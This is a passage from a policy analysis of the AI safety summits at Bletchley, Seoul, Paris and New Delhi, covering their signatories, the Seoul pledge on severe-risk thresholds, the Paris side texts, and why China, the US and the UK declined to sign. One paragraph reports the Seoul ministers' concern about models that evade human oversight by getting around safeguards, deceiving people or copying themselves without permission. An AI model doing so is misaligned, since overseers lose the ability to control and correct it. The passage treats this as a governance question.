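Even an accurate count can mislead, because the EU and its member states can each sign. The EU joined with six of its members at Bletchley and with all 27 in Paris. Of the 58 states on the Canadian copy of the Paris list, 36 were not among the original 28 at Bletchley, and 21 of those 36 were EU members. So much of the apparent growth between the two summits came from governments whose union had already joined the first text. The African Union Commission is also on the 60-name Paris list, but its joining did not add the African Union's 55 members, only seven of which are listed.

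The number of signatories is also hard to interpret without knowing how many governments could have signed. CSIS puts attendance at 30 countries for Bletchley and more than 100 for Paris, but the Paris figure covers researchers, companies and campaign groups as well as officials. A country whose only participant was a professor had no government there to sign, so the figure doesn't show that about 40 governments declined to sign. Arab News mentions "dozens of national delegations" in New Delhi without giving a number. New Delhi has the longest list of signatories in the series, but we can't tell whether a larger share of the governments present signed there than in Paris.

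Absences are just as hard to interpret. Pakistan is not on the New Delhi list, but it is unclear whether India invited it, so it may not have declined. Nigeria and Türkiye joined the Bletchley Declaration but are also missing from the New Delhi list, as are seven of the 58 states on the Canadian copy of the Paris list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Any of these governments may have objected to the text, not attended the summit, or failed to get approval in time. Only a public statement or good reporting can establish the reason, as it did for the United States and the United Kingdom in Paris.

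Finally, the published lists show which governments signed, but none records a reservation. Italy's doubts about the public-interest platform in Paris are in an EU document, not beside Italy's name, and India's list omits the EU's reported reservations about some of the New Delhi projects. The lists also don't show when a government that declined to sign agreed with part of the text. A UK spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the Paris statement, according to HCAMag, but the UK is counted the same way as a government that rejected all of it.

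### The host's choices

The host has to decide when to close the list. A deadline at the end of the summit gives undecided governments a reason to decide while their leaders and the press are present. It also shuts out governments that have no objection but need another week. An open list lets them in, as it did Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. But a late signature attracts little attention, and a government under pressure to join can always say it is still considering. While the list is open, an answer like Britain's on the last day in Paris, that discussions were ongoing, is hard to tell from a polite refusal.

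Hosts can invite late signatures publicly, as the Élysée did, or privately, as India mostly did. A public invitation reaches governments that the host has neglected, but it also prompts journalists to ask who is missing. A private one lets a minister decline without making news, which is probably why Vaishnaw would not discuss the countries that had yet to sign. He told reporters that "all important AI stakeholders are present and engaged", but did not say that they had signed.

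The hardest choice is whether to publish before the list of signatories is complete. France did, and the coverage was largely about the two missing names. India waited, so reporters had no early list to check for missing countries. But there was a day of headlines about the summit ending without a statement, and in the meantime the United States and India released a separate bilateral declaration on AI. Waiting makes most sense when the host expects an important government to sign soon. If the holdouts have already decided against signing, a delay only adds governments that were likely to sign anyway.

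A host could easily avoid most of the confusion over numbers by counting states and organisations separately and dating every name it adds or removes. The UK gave such a date for New Zealand in one sentence.

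## Issuing stronger statements among smaller groups

A host that wants many signatories usually has to keep its text general, because each additional government may object to something specific. The host can put the specific wording in a second statement for a smaller group to sign, instead of cutting it or moving it to a chair's summary.

Some of these smaller groups form because the host invited only certain governments to a session. Others form because some governments decline to sign a statement open to everyone present. The published lists of signatories look much the same in both cases.

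### The Bletchley session on safety testing

On 2 November 2023, the day after governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, the UK brought together leaders from ten countries and the European Union with ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China had joined the declaration but was absent from this session. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts of the Bletchley and Seoul summits invited China only to the ministers' meetings.

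The outcome of the session, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), gave governments a specific role in checking new AI models. They recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and share results with other countries where the models would be used. They would also work towards common testing methods and, eventually, common standards. As its contribution, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

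The declaration had also called for testing, but only in general terms. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, quotes its passage on evaluation metrics, testing tools and public sector capability. In the smaller session, governments then considered who should do the testing, at what stage, and who else should see the results.

The condition that governments collaborate with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" helps to explain why they did this in a smaller group. It would have been awkward in a text for the United States and China to sign together. The tests were also meant to cover national security, and governments rarely share such findings with rivals.

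Bird & Bird described the paper as "signed by 10 countries" and by leading companies, but its official title is a chair's statement of session outcomes. The UK wrote it as chair and reported what the participants had "recognised" and "acknowledged", so it falls somewhere between a chair's summary and a subset statement. The list of governments carries some weight because the UK named each one, and any of them could have protested if the account was wrong. It probably carries less weight than a text in which governments speak for themselves as "we". The commitments are also soft. Governments planned to invest "depending on their circumstances" and to share results only where they could do so safely and appropriately.

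### The same group in Seoul

Six months after Bletchley, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that were listed in the testing statement agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on safety science. In the annex, published by the UK Government as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they acknowledged the testing statement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the early summits as having "twin tracks", a larger one that included China and a smaller one for US allies.

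The leaders' Seoul Declaration is fairly general, even though the group that signed it was small. The signatories supported each other's efforts to create or expand safety institutes and said they would "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". They also pledged to protect "democratic values", a phrase that might have been harder to agree on if China had taken part in the negotiations.

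The annex is more practical and lists steps the governments might take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and building evaluations and data sets jointly. None is a firm promise, since the list begins "These steps may include". The annex ends with a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for safety science.

The governments acted on that ambition within six months. On 21 November 2024, safety institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, the network said it was "affirming and building on" the Seoul annex (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its membership differed slightly from the list of annex signatories. Germany and Italy had signed the annex and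 were potential members, but the US government confirmed in September that Kenya would be the final member at that stage, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Kenya had signed only the ministers' statement in Seoul.

The annex probably contributed to the network. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* noted that the American and British institutes were already working together, and CSIS reported that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes of their own. Bodies doing similar technical work would probably have cooperated anyway, but the annex gave them a common mandate from their leaders. The promise was easy to keep because the institutes had staff who could start the work.

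### What ministers signed on 22 May 2024

Unusually for a subset statement, the Seoul Ministerial Statement was more specific than the leaders' declaration of the day before and also had more signatories, with 27 countries and the EU. It still counts as a subset statement because China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. Compared with the original Bletchley list, Brazil, China and Ireland are missing, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. The ministers therefore kept nearly all of the Bletchley signatories while adding detail.

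Most of that detail concerns severe-risk thresholds, which apply to the risk a model would pose without adequate safeguards. In paragraph 1.2, ministers recognised three roles for governments: setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks, and helping to identify the thresholds. They applied the frameworks only to models that are "commercially or publicly available". The sentence on thresholds has no such limit, so it also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

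The same paragraph lists criteria that governments may consider in assessing a model:

- its capabilities, limitations and "propensities", meaning what it tends to do as well as what it can do
- its safeguards, including how well they withstand deliberate attack
- the uses and misuses that people can foresee
- where people deploy it, including any larger system it becomes part of
- its reach, and any other relevant factors.

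This is a sensible list, but ministers did not say how to weigh the items against each other. So a very capable model with strong safeguards could rank above or below a weaker model with none.

In paragraph 1.3, ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. They mentioned the treaties banning both types of weapon and a UN Security Council resolution on keeping them from non-state groups. To turn this into a threshold, governments would have to decide how much help counts as meaningful, and compared with what. A model that repeats a textbook gives less extra help than one that corrects a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory.

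In paragraph 1.4, ministers addressed models that evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying or adapting themselves without explicit human permission. They referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to do this, whereas the weapons paragraph refers only to capability. The difference makes sense because a weapons risk can come from a user's intentions, but a model may evade oversight without anyone asking it to. Ministers also wanted more empirical data on highly "agentic" models, which can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

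Neither paragraph covers cyberattacks, even though the Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity as a particular concern. Ministers said the two risks "could" be severe, so they did not rule out others.

The pledge is in paragraph W3, near the end. Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They planned to do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

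The wording gives the ministers a lot of discretion. They planned to work on thresholds and hoped to have proposals for others to consider. They did not promise to adopt any threshold or to act when a model crossed one, and they did not assign the work to a particular government or organisation. Still, the pledge had a specific topic and a date, so outsiders could check whether any proposals appeared in time.

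### How officials and reporters described the pledge

Officials and reporters often used stronger language than the ministers had signed.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 | "acknowledge our role" in identifying thresholds |
| Ministerial Statement, paragraph W3 | "plan to collaborate" to identify them, with the "ambition" of developing proposals |
| UK press release | countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" |
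| UK minister in Parliament | countries "agreed to set thresholds" |
| Computer Weekly headline | "27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk" |

The UK Government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, slightly overstates what the ministers agreed, though it mentions the "ambition of developing proposals" further down. The ministers never called the thresholds "shared", and "agreeing to develop" is firmer than planning to collaborate. The parliamentary statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, leaves out more of the qualifications, so a member of Parliament who heard it could reasonably have expected governments to produce actual thresholds.

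"Red lines" is the most misleading description, because AI policy researchers often use the term for capabilities that nobody should accept whatever the safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards would give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. It would be over the ministers' threshold, but its developer could still release it if the safeguards worked well enough. The Computer Weekly article did include the qualification about safeguards, and it noted that the statement "lacked specificity".

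The company pledges made at the same summit added to the confusion. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), 16 AI companies promised to set their own thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government made a matching promise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless describes the 27 countries and the EU as intending to define "these thresholds", meaning the companies' intolerable ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* goes further and lists agreement on how to respond to different thresholds as a step "agreed in Seoul", although the ministers had not mentioned responses.

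### Work on thresholds before the Paris summit

The main follow-up took place at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that researches public policy. In the summer of 2024 its secretariat opened a consultation on behalf of the co-chairs of an expert group. It later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, according to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In a survey of experts that followed, 166 of the 379 people invited gave their views on 98 statements (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

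The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also wanted different thresholds for different purposes, since a model may need closer study well before its developer should stop work. Most thought a company should publicly disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but they disagreed about what else it should do. They were also divided over how many thresholds there should be, how to justify them, and what role computing power should play as a measure.

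These results were useful evidence but not a government proposal. Schuett and colleagues concluded that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". They also warned that the survey might have made thresholds seem desirable, because it never asked participants directly whether thresholds were the right tool. Some members of the expert group raised that question when the team presented early results on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD (2025), they thought a threshold might suit a risk that rises sharply beyond a certain point, as with speed limits for cars, but not every risk. Others pointed out that measuring a risk is partly scientific, whereas deciding how much to tolerate is a value judgement.

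The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closer to intergovernmental work on the subject. Its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility. It mentions "tolerance levels or thresholds" once, as an example of criteria an assessor might use, and proposes none. Members also remained free to assess risks in their own way. The EU's AI Office coordinated the document with the UK, and the network planned to discuss how to take it further before the Paris summit, according to the European Commission.

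The network's members did not present the joint statement as a response to the ministers' pledge. They cited the Bletchley Declaration, the leaders' Statement of Intent and the company commitments by name, but not the Ministerial Statement. They may have counted it among the "other relevant initiatives" they mentioned. Still, the omission is surprising because the joint statement came only six months after Seoul and dealt with how to assess the risks for which the ministers wanted thresholds.

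In *AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsü Özcan of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked countries at the Paris summit to agree that they needed international thresholds and to adopt rough interim ones, which governments could refine later. The interim thresholds would combine a limit on the computing power used in training with a few dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to replicate itself. Özcan pointed out that regulators in radiology and food safety had used expert judgement to set interim limits where experimental data was scarce.

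On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on thresholds at a conference outside Paris. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* cited the Seoul ministers' ambition. But the first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?", which suggests that the organisers were still some way from having proposals.

American aviation regulators accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Several participants in the discussion doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and offer little accident data. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers ended with open questions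 about how to measure risks, build agreement and respond when a model crosses a threshold.

### Paris and the end of the deadline

The Paris statement did not mention thresholds, and there is no public sign that the Seoul signatories jointly made any proposals. Transformer's highly critical article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that the summit "ignored" the Seoul promises entirely. That is a fair description of the leaders' text, but the session on 7 February was an official side event. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet noted in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the summit programme also left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised to produce safety frameworks by then.

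France's wider agenda and the recent change of government in Washington may both have contributed to the lapse. The technical problem was also hard, as the OECD survey showed, and nine months may have been too short to solve it.

The technical difficulty is a better explanation for the lack of agreed thresholds than for the lack of any proposals. The ministers had already named two kinds of dangerous capability, and several companies had published thresholds that governments could have adapted. Officials could have offered a rough draft and listed the disagreements. A more ordinary explanation may be that nobody was responsible for drafting proposals. The Seoul leaders' annex had safety institutes to carry it out, but no secretariat answered to the 27 ministers, and the next host had not promised to put their work on the agenda.

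### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Governments have still not agreed on a common set of severe-risk thresholds. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* still listed agreeing on them as a next step for the summits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which quotes the ministers' goal, reports that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set.

AI companies, however, have written many thresholds of their own. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than half of them in 2025. These frameworks have had some practical effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule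 out that a model had crossed a threshold.

The ministers' pledge probably had little to do with the company frameworks. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore gives the Seoul texts too much credit when it traces the start of such efforts to them. The summit may well have persuaded more companies to publish, but the more likely cause is the companies' own commitments, which required a framework by the Paris summit. Even so, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not published a framework.

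Some thresholds are now in law, though negotiators settled the best-known one, in the EU's AI Act, before the Seoul summit. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government if they used more than 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Both figures measure the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Most experts in the OECD survey thought that regulators should not use such figures alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

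Laws increasingly require developers to have safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. California was not a party to the Seoul statement, and the EU was already preparing its rules in 2024. Lawmakers may have found it easier to require frameworks once companies had promised to write them, but that again would be an effect of the company commitments.

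*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also explains why governments might still want common thresholds. Companies have set theirs "in an ad hoc manner", and each company's protections are less effective if its rivals do not adopt similar ones. The public is not much safer if one developer withholds a dangerous capability and another releases it. Companies can also change their thresholds when they like. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but outsiders have to check each version to see whether the company has raised or lowered its standards.

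The institutes' network, the most obvious place for governments to work together on thresholds, has concentrated on measurement. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", with the UK as coordinator (UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The United States remained a member, although NIST (2026) stresses American interests and "gold-standard measurement science" in describing the US role. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable.

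This guidance may later help governments apply a common threshold, because they would first need comparable test results. But it developed from the leaders' annex, and it does not define what result would make a risk severe.

The ministers' pledge therefore had a fairly small effect. The OECD and the UK institute cited it when they organised their session, and the paper by Schuett and colleagues opens with the Seoul texts as evidence of growing interest in thresholds. The UK's technology department also set up a dedicated email address on thresholds. The pledge seems to have given officials a reason to spend time on thresholds and invite experts to discuss them. Without it, there would probably have been a little less research and one fewer event in Paris, while company frameworks, the EU's rules and the institutes' network would have been much the same.

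### Side texts at the Paris summit

France offered governments several smaller texts alongside the main statement. Each covered one subject, so a government could join the texts it liked and decline the rest. Unlike the Bletchley testing statement, which was a stronger version of the Bletchley declaration, these texts were not stronger versions of the main statement.

The broadest was the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners, including 37 technology companies. It names ten supporting governments: Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Norway, South Korea and the UK.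 UNEP (2025), in a slightly later or looser count, reports more than 100 partners and eleven countries.

Joining the coalition involves no binding or financial commitment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators suppliers and chip designers form coalition for sustainable AI*. Members do not endorse the projects that the coalition lists unless they choose to take part in them, according to the Sustainable AI Coalition. A government's membership therefore shows only that it is interested in the subject, though some of the projects may prove valuable, such as a roadmap for common standards on measuring AI's environmental impact.

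Ten countries adopted a charter on AI in the public interest, which favours openness, accountability and access to good data. The countries listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* are the nine founding members of the public-interest platform plus Switzerland. France also planned to work with technology companies, philanthropic groups and other countries to start a public-interest AI foundation called Current AI with $400 million and raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025). Governments could adopt the charter without giving anything to the foundation, so adoption is weak evidence that a country would help fund it.

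France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which government agencies from 18 other countries also signed, including India, Singapore, Canada and the UK. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data or tricking a model into revealing confidential information, and ends with a checklist for organisations that use AI. An agency can usually sign technical advice without involving its head of government, which makes agreement easier. The American and British cybersecurity agencies had jointly led work on similar guidelines in 2023, but no American agency signed the French document.

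The UK made the most visible use of the option to sign smaller agreements without signing the main declaration. When a member of the House of Lords asked why the government had not signed the declaration, the minister Baroness Twycross replied in July 2025 that the UK agreed with much of it and that its "signing of agreements at the Summit on sustainability and cybersecurity" reflected this (Twycross, 2025). The government had made the same point to the press during the summit, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. British ministers could cite the smaller agreements as evidence that they were still cooperating with France.

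| Paris text | Governments named | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main statement | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission on the 60-name list | No | No | Yes |
| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | 10 on the French ministry's list | Yes | No | No |
| Charter on public-interest AI | 10 | No | No | No |
| Cybersecurity risk analysis | Agencies from France and 18 other countries | Yes | No | No |

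Unlike the UK, China joined the main statement but none of the smaller texts. The United States joined none of the four texts. But some companies from both countries joined the coalition, whose founding members include Nvidia, AMD and IBM from the United States and Baidu from China.

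## Declining to sign: China in Seoul, the US and UK in Paris

Establishing why a government did not sign a summit declaration requires evidence beyond the list of signatories. People usually assume that the government objected to the text, but its absence from the list is not enough to confirm this.

Six questions help to sort the cases:

- Did the host invite the government to the session that produced the text?
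- Did the government attend, and who represented it?
- Did it see the text in time?
- Did it sign anything else at the summit?
- What reason did it give?
- Who gave the reason, and when?

The first things to establish are whether a government was invited and whether it attended, because these determine whether there is a non-signature to explain. Comparing its response to other texts helps distinguish an objection to particular wording from an objection to the host or the whole summit. A minister's on-the-record explanation deserves more weight than an unnamed official's, and both deserve more than a reporter's or academic's reading of a speech. Even a minister's explanation is not proof, since a government with several reasons can choose which one to publish.

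| | China, Seoul leaders' session | China, Seoul ministers' session | United States, Paris | United Kingdom, Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attended? | No | Yes | Yes, vice president | Yes, technology secretary |
| Saw the text in time? | Does not apply | Unknown | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Signed another text there? | No | No | No | Yes, on sustainability and cybersecurity |
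| Reason given | None needed | None known | None at the time | Too little clarity on global governance and too little on national security |
| Who gave it? | – | – | – | Prime minister's office and several ministers |

### China in Seoul

China is not among the ten countries that joined the European Union in the leaders' Seoul Declaration. CSIS reported that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' text was not a refusal to sign and does not show what it thought of the wording.

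China declined to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), named 19 governments, including China, as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. The other 18 all joined the statement. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, also reported that China took part in the summit talks but did not sign.

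The Seoul ministerial statement opens by naming every country whose minister joined, and China is not among them. *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, from the think tank Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, is therefore wrong about that statement when it says Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. The error may have come from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges made at the same summit. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined them, but its signature did not commit the Chinese government.

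Beijing does not seem to have given a public reason for declining to sign. Yang's (2024) article on the summit in the state-owned China Daily, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, lists the leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration and mentions Zhipu, but does not mention the ministers' statement.

China's reasons for not signing can only be inferred. Beijing may have disliked that the ministers' text was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, especially on severe-risk thresholds. But China had already agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the ministers in Seoul only planned to work on thresholds.

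China may also have been short of time. The EU had the final versions only nine days before the ministers met, and China may have received them no earlier.

China's exclusion from the leaders' session seems a likelier explanation than either of these. MLex noted that the ministers undertook to put into practice the themes of the declaration adopted at that session. Signing would have meant helping to implement other governments' text, which included a pledge to protect "democratic values". China did sign the main texts at Bletchley and in Paris, where the host offered the same declaration to everyone. This is still a guess, which a Chinese official or a leaked draft would have to confirm.

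Despite the absence, South Korea's presidential office presented China's attendance at the ministers' session as a step towards Chinese leaders taking part in later summits, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

### The United States in Paris

The United States took part in the Paris summit, sending Vice President JD Vance, and it must have known the declaration's text. The Council of the European Union circulated the wording to member states three days before the summit opened, journalists already had a draft, and reports of American objections appeared before the final day.

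Reuters reported that the US government did not immediately explain why it had not signed. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, later wrote that the US had declined to give its reasons. Most accounts therefore rely on Vance's speech on 11 February, the summit's last day, or on reports about wording that American officials disliked.

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the administration would keep American AI ahead of the rest of the world and make the US the partner of choice for other countries. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that American AI had to stay free from ideological bias and could not become a tool for censorship, and that AI should make workers more productive, not replace them.

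Vance directed some of his sharpest criticism at Europe. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and about the cost of complying with its data protection law, the GDPR. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. He also argued that large companies often ask for safety regulation because it protects them from smaller rivals. Without naming China, he warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes never benefits a country in the long term.

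Vance did not mention the Paris statement when he set out these four points, but reporters used the speech to explain the refusal. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Hallam (2025) asked why the US had declined and answered with quotations from Vance. The speech is reasonable background, but it does not match the statement very well. The statement's main paragraphs never mention regulation, and signing it would not have committed the US to anything resembling the two European laws.

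Vance and the signatories agreed on some subjects. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green pointed out in *Expert Comment*, a University of Oxford commentary, that the statement also favoured innovation without market concentration and a future in which AI benefits workers. CSIS found that the Trump administration clearly agreed with President Macron's shift in focus from risk to investment and lighter regulation. Macron told the summit that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that AI needed rules if people were to trust it.

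Vance's speech suggests a few parts of the text that the US might have objected to. He wanted far more energy for AI, which Tasioulas and colleagues thought might conflict with the signatories' aim of making AI "sustainable for people and the planet". They also thought some people might see ideological bias in the call for AI to be inclusive and follow international frameworks. Vance also attacked European rules on "so-called misinformation", and an administration that regards such rules as censorship could easily have objected to the promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". These are all inferences, because the speech was not about the declaration.

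Press reports are more direct about the particular wording at issue, but they differ. Earlier accounts named existential risk, the environment, the United Nations and multilateral language in general. CSIS added references to inclusivity and diversity. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025) mentioned reported concern about wording that included "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". None of these three lists comes from a named American official.

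US objections to the environmental and multilateral passages are the best supported, because they appear in separate accounts. An objection to "open" is harder to believe, since Vance called for a "spirit of openness and collaboration". The case for objections to "inclusive" and "diversity" falls between these. In the statement, diversity refers to languages and the range of organisations developing AI, not to the hiring programmes that the Trump administration was then trying to abolish, but the words could still have been a problem. Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that the refusal was unsurprising because the administration "blacklists these terms".

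When Transformer published the leaked draft before the summit, it said the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made an American signature doubtful. The US did not sign, which is some evidence that the wording mattered, though an administration less than a month old might have been wary of any text its predecessor had helped to prepare. The US signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so it was not opposed to summit declarations in principle.

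### The United Kingdom in Paris

There is much more evidence about the British case, most of it from the government. Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not attend, but Technology Secretary Peter Kyle did. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that Kyle told Politico on 10 February, after the American objections had become public, that the UK "was in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French". *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament two weeks after the summit, also describes close work with the French team throughout. The UK therefore saw the text, took part in the talks and decided not to sign.

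The government's main explanation has stayed the same. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Vallance gave the same reasons in February 2025, and Twycross repeated them almost word for word in July.

These criticisms of the text are accurate. In their paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised only to keep working on information integrity and transparency. They did not mention national security, cyberattacks or weapons. On governance, they called for "a global reflection" and restated a commitment to two UN initiatives, a dialogue and a scientific panel. They said little about who would do what after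 Paris.

Other British statements suggest that the UK disagreed with parts of the declaration, as well as finding it incomplete. On the day of the refusal, Downing Street also said that the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) quotes the AI minister, Feryal Clark, on "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". A sentence that contradicts a government's policy is harder to sign than an incomplete text, because the government can supply missing parts in its own speech.

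Nobody in government has publicly identified such a sentence. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords in April 2025 which words ministers had wanted removed. Lord Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Twycross's letter to a different peer in July added nothing to the original explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, had already told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

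### Was Britain following Washington?

Many observers thought the UK government's explanation was incomplete. They believed the UK declined to sign because the US did, and came up with its stated reasons afterward. Figueiredo and Hersey reported speculation to this effect on the day. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the decision reflected both strategic alignment with the US and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

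The circumstances lend this reading some support. The two refusals came on the same day, after the American objections were already public. Kyle had called the US an "unignorable force". The BBC reported that Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and that the UK was trying to stay on good terms with both Washington and the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley had advised the UK to consider declining if the US did, but he was a former official, so his advice shows only that the idea was circulating.

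The government denied it. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman told reporters, "this is about our own national interest". The next morning Sky News asked the communities minister, Alex Norris, whether Britain had sided with the new administration, and he answered "No", according to LBC. Starmer's official spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to accept, since City AM reports that the American objections were already public when Kyle spoke to Politico the day before. It might be defensible if the spokesperson meant that the US had given no formal explanation.

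A denial is easy to make, so Britain's actions are better evidence. It joined the Paris coalition on sustainable AI and signed the cybersecurity paper, while the United States did neither. If Britain had simply been copying the United States, it would have had good reason to avoid the sustainability text in particular, because the environment was one of the reported American objections. The Law Gazette also observed that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons": judging by its stated complaint, Britain seemed to find the text too weak, while Vance's speech suggested that the United States feared too much regulation.

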